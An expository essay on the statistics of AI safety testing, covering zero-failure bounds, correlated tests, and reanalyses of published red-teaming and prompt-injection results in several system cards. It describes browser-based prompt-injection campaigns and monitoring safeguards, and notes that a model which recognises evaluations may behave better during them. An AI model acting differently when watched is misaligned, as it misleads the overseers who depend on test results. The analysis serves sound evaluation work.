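AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a result with no failures is good evidence against a 1% failure rate but very weak evidence against a 0.1% rate. Seven of the eight test sets that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence if there are no failures. Even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to do the same for a 0.1% rate. These conclusions assume that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful for AdvBench because many of its requests are near-duplicates.

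Comparing two models takes many more prompts than certifying one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Kaur's second calculation measures how much a clean record should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is an unacceptable p or that it is an acceptable p/2. A clean record multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

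[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts, this factor is 0.07 if p is 1%, and 0.77 if p is 0.1%. A factor of 0.07 would change even odds to about 1 to 14, while a factor of 0.77 would hardly change them.

The factor that a developer should require depends on the stakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. A clean record must therefore multiply the odds by no more than

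τ = 1/(L × O)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the initial odds are even, τ is 0.01. The developer then needs 915 prompts without a failure if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

These numbers are sensitive to the inputs. If the developer starts with odds of 1 to 9 instead of even odds, 478 prompts are enough at a rate of 1%. If the alternative to 1% is a rate of zero instead of 0.5%, the required number falls by about half. A developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to choose favourable values, so anyone who relies on this threshold should publish L and O as well as the test result.

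Kaur also concludes that, at a rate of 1%, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%. In 520 prompts, we would expect 5.2 failures at 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%. One failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it reduces the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold, while a clean record reduces them about fourteenfold. When the higher rate is 0.1%, however, a single failure counts against the model, raising the odds of that rate by about half.

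### Whether the test would have found the failure

A clean result is informative only if an unsafe model would probably have failed the same test. Kaur uses q₁ for the chance that a test makes an unsafe model misbehave, and q₀ for the chance that it makes an acceptable model misbehave. One clean test multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

q₁ could be much higher for a whole red-team campaign, treated as a single trial, than for one prompt. In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so one clean campaign reduces the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same if q₁ were 0.1% and q₀ were 0.05%. But if q₀ for the campaign is 0.85, even five clean campaigns reduce the odds by less than a factor of eight, because the attack usually succeeds against acceptable models too.

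A developer can measure q₁ by running the attack on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack succeeds on them. If the model under test recognizes evaluations and behaves better during them, the attack's success rate on the control overstates how likely the attack is to expose the ability in that model.

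### The influence of prior beliefs

Analysts with different prior beliefs usually reach similar conclusions when a test contains several failures, but less often when it contains none. Winkler and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the risk for the 167 patients using various Beta priors meant to represent ignorance, and the bounds ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on the old agent, with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%, gave a bound of 0.11%.

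They also show that a high bound is not always the cautious choice. A screening programme for rare metabolic disorders had tested about 13,000 newborns without a false positive when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gives a chance of less than 2% that she had the disorder. Using their own best estimate of the rate gives a chance of 5.3%. A developer who overstates a safety monitor's false-alarm rate will likewise be too quick to dismiss its first alarm.

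### Tests that depend on the one before

Engineers who assess safety-critical software also rely on long records without failures, such as thousands of simulated emergencies that a reactor's shutdown system handles correctly. Software failures tend to come in bursts. The conditions that trigger a failure may persist, as when an aircraft stays in bad weather, or one error may corrupt a program's memory and cause more.

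*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) represents such bursts with a Markov model, in which each result depends only on the one before it. The model, which Klotz introduced in 1973, has two parameters, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger.

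The overall rate has to stay at x from one test to the next, which determines the chance a that a failure follows a success. A failure can follow either a failure or a success, so x = xλ + (1 − x)a, and therefore a = x(1 − λ)/(1 − x). For n tests to be clean, the first must pass and then each of the other n − 1 must pass after a success. The chance of this is

(1 − x) × [1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

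With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, the chance of a clean record is 5% if the tests are independent and 73% if λ is 0.9. When λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts that average ten tests, so bursts must be rare for the overall rate to stay at 1%, and 300 consecutive tests will often miss them all. Reducing the chance of a clean record to 5% in that case would take nearly 3,000 tests. If λ is 1, all the results are the same, and the chance of a clean record is 99% however many tests there are.

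Like the block bootstrap, this model suits results that come in a meaningful order, such as an agent's consecutive actions, but not results from prompts in separate conversations. It also assumes that the failure rate and the strength of dependence stay constant.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The tester rarely knows λ, and a test record without failures provides little evidence about it. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require the assessor to choose a full prior distribution. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 75% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The method takes every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs, updates each on the test results, and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the system meets its target.

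Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply this method to a system with a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000, starting from the 75% confidence just described. The table shows the lowest confidence that their formulas give after a clean record, first for an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent, and then for one who sees a 5% chance that they are positively correlated.

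| Clean tests | Confidence if certain of independence | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

Confidence in the last column rises and then falls, although every test passes, because the worst prior assigns the 5% doubt to a system that barely misses the target and whose test results always agree. Such a system has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, whereas a good system that fails independently once in 100,000 tests has a 5% chance of passing 300,000. A long enough clean record is therefore better explained by the bad system.

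This explanation does not require the tests to affect each other. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests might all be too easy, or that the method for checking results might miss failures. In an AI evaluation, a grader that cannot recognize a certain kind of harm would produce the same pattern.

The decline does not occur if the assessor's initial 75% is confidence that the system never fails. Confidence then rises towards 94% and stays there, because a perfect system also passes every test. Salako and Zhao consider perfection possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for driving software that relies on machine learning. A language model is much more like the driving software.

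### When assuming independence is safe

Salako and Zhao calculated 99% bounds on the failure rate after 100,000 tests without a failure. For a system that cannot be perfect, the bound was about 1 in 21,000 assuming the tests were independent. Allowing a prior probability of about 0.3% that the tests were positively correlated raised it to 1 in 10. For a system that might be perfect, the same prior probability raised the bound only from about 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 23,000.

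The possibility of negative correlation, where one failure makes the next less likely, has almost no effect on what a record without failures supports. Negative correlation would probably have produced some failures in a long test, so a record without any is evidence against it.

Assuming independence can be the more cautious choice early in testing. In one comparison, an assessor who was very sceptical of independence was at first more confident in the system than one who assumed it. The sceptic gave little weight to the possibility that the system was only slightly worse than the target, which is the kind of bad system most likely to pass a short test. After more tests without failures, the sceptic became the less confident of the two. The assumption is therefore most dangerous when a developer cites a very long record without failures to support a claim about a very rare failure.

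Developers may care more about the chance that a system will keep working without a failure than about its failure rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model completes its next n independent tasks without failing. With a uniform prior, a model that has passed 1,000 independent tests has only about a 50% chance of passing the next 1,000. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest value this kind of probability can take across many priors. Both papers' formulas assume independent tasks, and the first paper explicitly excludes agents whose memory or tools connect one task to the next.

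### Why some failures can support more confidence than none

Salako and Zhao also found that, after enough testing, a record with a few failures can support more confidence than a clean one. They considered self-driving cars with a target of at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. If the assessor had any doubt about positive correlation, a clean record eventually reduced the lowest justifiable confidence. With a few failures among enough successful miles, confidence could approach certainty.

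The failures help because they rule out perfect correlation, the possibility that caused the decline. If the results always agreed, the record would contain only successes or only failures, so a mixed record proves that λ is less than 1. Any remaining correlation would make further failures likely at some point in a very long test. If none occur, a low failure rate becomes the best explanation.

Each failure still greatly increases the amount of successful testing the assessor needs, and consecutive failures increase it further. The result also depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. If the failures are isolated and the assessor initially thought positive correlation at least as likely as the system meeting its design goal, the lowest justifiable confidence is zero, however many successes follow.

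A developer can get part of this benefit without waiting for the released model to fail. If a positive control fails the same test, the prompts can cause failures and the grader can detect them.

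## Published safety claims checked against their data

Correcting for clustering widens the interval around a failure rate but normally leaves the rate itself unchanged. The correction alone can therefore show that the data are too weak to support a developer's safety claim, but not that the model is less safe than claimed. It can, however, disprove a claim about the statistics themselves. If a developer calls an improvement statistically significant and the clustered interval includes zero, that statement is wrong even if the model did improve. In the cases below, the correction removes the support for several claims but proves none of them false.

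### Claude 2: four prompts out of 328

Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. According to Kaur, the model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 answers, but the four are prompts, not individual answers. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts that draw such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%.

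A user receives one answer at a time, so a claim about deployment requires the rate per answer, and the published figures are not enough to calculate it. If one harmful answer was enough to put a prompt among the four, those prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful answers, for a measured rate between 0.24% and 1.22% per answer. Kaur adds an example of clustering, in which the attack worked in about half of the sampled answers to one of the four prompts.

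On this reading, the 1.2% is a rate of success within five attempts. The data support that figure, with a wide interval, but cannot support a claim about single answers. Publishing the number of harmful answers would have settled the question with no extra effort.

### No successful browser attack on Claude Opus 5

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that professional red teamers' attacks on Claude Opus 5 through a web browser had failed in all 129 test scenarios. This result required auto mode, which combines probes that look for injected instructions in incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Some public statements went further. The Decoder's headline was *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article explains that the result depends on auto mode. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling the model "very hard to prompt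 inject successfully".

With auto mode on, the attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and all 1,290 failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23%. But attempts at the same scenario were strongly correlated when there were no safeguards. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, which would have broken about 40 scenarios if attempts were independent, but the attackers broke only 11. A beta-binomial model fitted to these two figures gives a correlation (ρ) of about 0.6 between attempts at the same scenario. If the same ρ applies with auto mode on, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.0%. With no assumption about ρ, it is 2.3%, which is also the bound on the share of scenarios that ten attempts would break.

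Anthropic ran the test with and without extended thinking and recorded no successful attacks in either case. The second run adds little evidence because it used the same scenarios. The 129 scenarios may not be independent, since one red teamer's attacks probably resemble each other. If the scenarios fell into 26 groups, and all scenarios in a group always gave the same result, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 11%.

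The statement that no attack succeeded is accurate, but the data cannot show that auto mode has solved the problem. If 2.3% of scenarios were vulnerable, an attacker who tried 100 unrelated ones would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. Anthropic warns that attackers can operate at scale, because a single malicious page can compromise any agent that reads it. However, the test is harder than ordinary use, because Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees the attack, and because real attackers usually cannot practise on the deployment they are targeting.

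The card also allows comparisons between models:

| Model, with extended thinking | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

With auto mode on, the test cannot distinguish the four models. Without safeguards, Opus 5 is clearly more robust than Opus 4.8, with a gap of 54 percentage points across 129 scenarios and a 95% interval of about ±10. The interval would include zero only if those scenarios carried as little information as four independent ones.

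Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 its strongest model on this test without safeguards, and The Decoder repeats the comparison between 0.93% and 3.7%. Those figures are the share of attack attempts that succeeded. Attackers broke nearly as many scenarios with Sonnet 5 as with Opus 5, but they succeeded less often in each broken scenario. Someone worried about even one successful attack has little reason to prefer either model on this evidence.

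### A lead based on 28 scenarios

Anthropic also reports results on a prompt injection benchmark that it built with Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as the most robust model it evaluated.

Readers can limit the uncertainty in these rates without seeing the results for each scenario. Every scenario contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the average, and numbers in that range with an average of p vary most when each is either 0 or 1. The standard error of the average is therefore at most about √(p(1 − p)/28) if the scenarios are independent. Applying this limit to both models in a comparison gives a cautious interval for the gap:

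| Compared with Opus 5 (2.0%) | Success within 15 attempts | Gap (points) | Cautious 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.6 | −7 to 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 3.5 | −6 to 13 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | 14.5 | −0.2 to 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 18.0 | 2 to 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 41.9 | 23 to 61 |

An analyst with the scenario results could probably narrow these intervals by pairing the models' results on each scenario, since all the models faced the same attacks. The cautious calculation supports a lead over the two GPT-5.6 models but not over Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5.

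Counting successful attacks points to the same conclusion. A scenario has 40 attacks on average. If one of the 40 works, a random draw of 15 includes it 37.5% of the time, which adds 1.3 points to the average over 28 scenarios. If Anthropic ran each attack once, the 3.5-point gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 amounts to two or three successful attacks in separate scenarios, and the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 amounts to less than one. Repeated runs of each attack would raise these counts, but runs of the same attack also form a cluster.

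This benchmark therefore cannot show on its own that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8. The claim is still probably true, because the browser test and two other tests in the card strongly support it. In coding tests without extended thinking, for instance, attackers broke 38 of 40 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and 8 of 40 with Opus 5.

### Six thousand failed attempts on one assistant

In a public challenge in 2026, about 6,000 attacks on an AI assistant all failed. If we treat the attacks as independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.05%.

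The bound is much too low if participants tried similar things or built on their own earlier attempts. It is then better to count participants than attempts. For example, if 600 people had made ten attempts each, the bound on the share of such people who would succeed would be 0.5%.

Even when we count participants, the results describe only this assistant. For a claim about AI assistants in general, the challenge counts as a single test with no failure, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of vulnerable assistants is 95%. The record is good evidence that this assistant could resist the people who attacked it, but almost no evidence about an assistant with a different model, different instructions or different tools.

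### Statistical significance in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as generally on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking on difficult prompts, with "statistically significant improvements" on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity. That sentence doesn't specify the test or the unit of analysis, so a reader cannot tell how much clustering would make the result non-significant. A difference of two ordinary standard errors stops being significant once the design effect exceeds 1.04, and a difference of three once it exceeds 2.3.

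Besides clustering, the comparison may be biased because OpenAI built these prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly. If GPT-5.2 Thinking or a close predecessor was one of those models, the prompts over-represent the older model's weaknesses, and a new model can score better on them without being safer overall. Some categories may also appear to change by chance. Among 20 categories with no real change, one would on average look significant at the 5% level.

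OpenAI also uses significance to play down a bad result, writing that minor regressions on sexual image prompts "had low statistical significance". A weak test can give low significance even if the model got worse. With 100 independent prompts per model, a fall in safe responses from 98% to 93% would not be significant in an unpaired comparison, although failures would have more than tripled. Readers would need a confidence interval to see how large a regression is consistent with the data.

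OpenAI reports the share of its model's messages in simulated mental health conversations that comply with its policies. Messages in the same conversation share a user and a history, and one unsafe reply can lead to another. The conversation is therefore the unit to count, and an error bar that treats each message as independent would be too narrow.

Another estimate in the card is far more precise than any plausible sample can justify. From conversations resembling real traffic, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, which implies a failure rate of 0.0466%. With simple random sampling, estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value at 95% confidence would take about 820,000 independent conversations. Estimating it to within one unit of the last digit would take about 1.8 billion. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to look for large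 regressions. Far less data can support its much more modest conclusion that very significant increases in harmful behaviour are unlikely.

For one capability test, the card gives enough detail to repeat the comparison. Each model attacked 15 simulated computer networks, with 16 attempts at each, and passed a scenario if at least one attempt succeeded. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, a difference OpenAI calls a "step down". The two models differ on a single scenario, so one would have come out ahead even if they were equally capable. OpenAI also writes that GPT-5.4 Thinking outperforms earlier models. It passed four scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex passed. Two equally capable models would split five disagreements at least that unevenly 38% of the time.

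Both statements are true of these 15 scenarios, but the data cannot support extending them to new ones. This limitation had no practical effect, because OpenAI applied its safeguards for highly capable models anyway.

### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports intervals for dangerous capabilities from a bootstrap that resamples attempts but keeps the problems fixed. These intervals may be correct for performance on those problems, but they can mislead readers who want to know how the model would perform on similar new ones. Suppose a model always solves ten of 20 problems and never solves the other ten. This bootstrap would give 50% with no uncertainty, while the ordinary interval for a new set of similar problems would be about ±22 points.

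OpenAI warns about very small datasets, and also notes that the intervals can be too tight when a model has had few attempts at a problem and solves it almost always or almost never. Such results appear in the card's test of laboratory work done on a computer, which had three tasks, including ordering DNA online. Many entries are 0%, for which the bootstrap interval would have no width. OpenAI reports ten attempts, but some of the rates are 17%, 83% and 92%, which fit twelve attempts and are impossible with ten. After twelve independent failures, the upper bound on the success rate is 22%.

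OpenAI concluded that models could not yet fully automate biological tasks of this kind. That conclusion holds for the three tasks it tested. On one task, only one of the 16 combinations of model and software succeeded, and it did so in 10% of attempts. But three tasks are weak evidence about laboratory work in general, and OpenAI tells readers to treat all its capability results as lower bounds.

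Miller praises the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a rare example of a report with confidence intervals, but he found some of the intervals too narrow and others too wide. Those for reading tests are probably too narrow because they don't account for questions that share a passage.

The Llama 3 intervals tend to be too wide for tests with partial credit. The report used √(p(1 − p)/n) throughout, which is right when every answer scores 0 or 1. Some tests instead use an F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. If every answer scored 0.8, the scores would not vary, but the formula would give the same standard error as if 80% of answers scored 1 and 20% scored 0. On a reading test with F1 scores, this error widens the interval while ignoring correlation between questions narrows it, and the original data are needed to tell which effect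 is larger.

Miller's criticism means that readers cannot use the published intervals to decide which differences between models are real. It does not require recalculating the Llama 3 scores or imply that any of them is wrong.

### Results that survive correction

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether politically loaded wording changes the opinions that language models express. It asked ten models about ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One treatment changed only the terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The other built an assumption into the question, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Under each treatment, the models answered by multiple choice and in free text, which gave 40 comparisons.

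Each comparison used 23 combinations of topic and country, because not every topic applied in every country. All 40 effects were significant in paired tests that treated these combinations as independent. But a model that reacts strongly to loaded terms about climate policy in one country will probably do so in the other two. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues clustered the results by topic, 38 of the 40 effects remained significant.

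The two effects that did not remain significant were both effects of built-in assumptions on multiple-choice answers. On a five-point scale, they were 0.37 points for Command A (p = 0.102) and 0.34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (p = 0.164), compared with an average of 1.14 points for assumptions. A change of terms with an effect of only 0.16 points remained significant. Consistency matters as well as size, so a small effect that is similar across topics can remain significant while a larger one that comes mainly from a few topics may not.

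The study also tested the effect of giving the model information about the user. Several small effects of race and age were no longer statistically significant when standard errors were clustered by topic. The effect of a stated political ideology was much larger, with gaps of 0.61 to 1.48 points between liberal and conservative users. Ten topics are few for clustering, so p-values near the significance threshold are somewhat unreliable. The main finding does not depend on those p-values, since every model moved in the expected direction under both treatments and in both answer formats.

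One of OpenAI's claims about o3-mini is similarly robust. Red teamers judged o3-mini's answers safer than GPT-4o's 73.3% of the time (±4.0 points). The interval would have to be almost six times wider to include 50%, which would require a design effect of about 34.

The finding that o3-mini and o1 are comparable is less precise than it appears. The red teamers who wrote the conversations preferred o3-mini 51.9% of the time (±3.8 points), and other red teamers who rated the same conversations preferred it 50.4% of the time (±0.6 points). The second interval would normally require about 40 times as many independent ratings as the first. Ratings of the same conversation are not independent, so the second interval is probably too narrow. The two models are still comparable, but the data may establish this only to within about four points, not one.

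### What system cards report

Kaur found no information about dependence in nine developer documents, including the Claude 2 card. Only one result in all nine included exact numbers of both failures and trials. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit to separate work, so these findings describe only these nine documents.

Kaur also calculated whether common safety benchmarks could detect a halving of the failure rate, the improvement developers most often claim. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison on HarmBench's 400 prompts has a 19% chance of detecting the change. The chance is 23% for AdvBench's 520 prompts and 59% for the 2,100 questions in a subset of SafetyBench. If the rate starts at 8%, four of the eight test sets are large enough to detect a halving. These figures assume independent prompts, so the real chances are lower when prompts share a template.

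The review by Beyer and colleagues suggests the same limitation. They found that typical safety benchmarks have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With so few prompts, a developer can show that a model rarely fails, but can seldom show that it fails less often than the previous model if both are already fairly safe. Neither review reanalysed a published claim and found the opposite result.

Newer system cards give more of the necessary information. For its adaptive attacks on Opus 5, Anthropic publishes the number of scenarios, the number of attempts at each, and the success rates per scenario and per attempt. A reader can estimate ρ from these figures, as in the browser test. Anthropic also calls a difference of one successful attack in 2,800 indistinguishable from noise. Yet its tables print the best score in bold and underline the second best. Anthropic notes that this formatting ignores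 the margin of error, but a reader who skims the table sees a ranking that the data may not support.

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also reports 1,220 tests of malicious coding requests and legitimate security work, but these are 122 prompts run ten times each, and only 61 of the prompts are malicious. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the malicious requests and Sonnet 5 refused 92.4%. The confidence interval for Opus 5 is ±2.5 points if all 610 runs of the malicious prompts are independent, but could be as wide as ±8 points if runs of the same prompt always agree.

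The test of election-related misuse has 12 scenarios with ten conversations each. According to the card, Opus 5 without a system prompt responded appropriately 91% (± 4%) of the time, but the table's caption does not define the ± sign. For 120 independent yes-or-no results, a 95% interval would be ±5 points, and clustering by scenario would normally make it wider. If ±4 is a 95% interval, it may therefore describe only these 12 scenarios, or the grader may have given partial credit. If it is one standard error, it would fit a correlation within scenarios (ρ) of about 0.15, and the 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide. The models in the table score between 87% and 93%, so under either reading Anthropic can reasonably conclude that Opus 5 is in line with recent models.

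Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful single-turn requests about elections, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.0% on its failure rate if the prompts are independent. It also refused 0.17% of the time on a set of 300 harmless prompts. One refusal in 300 answers would be 0.33%, so the reported rate suggests that Anthropic collected at least two answers per prompt. The bound for harmful requests should still use a sample size of 300, because repeated answers don't increase the number of distinct prompts.

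An earlier Anthropic page on browser attacks reports about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each rate, with up to 100 attempts per test environment. If every environment had 100 attempts, there were 22 to 32 environments. If attempts within an environment were also as correlated as in the Opus 5 browser test (ρ = 0.6), 2,700 attempts would be equivalent to about 45 independent ones.

After that correction, the page's evidence for the improved safeguards is stronger than its evidence for the new model, although the sample sizes shown beside these two main claims are about the same. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5. The corrected interval for this gap is about ±13 points, so the difference could be due to chance unless pairing narrows the interval considerably. Improved safeguards reduced the rate for Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%.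 This 11.8-point drop just exceeds its corrected margin of 10.9 points.
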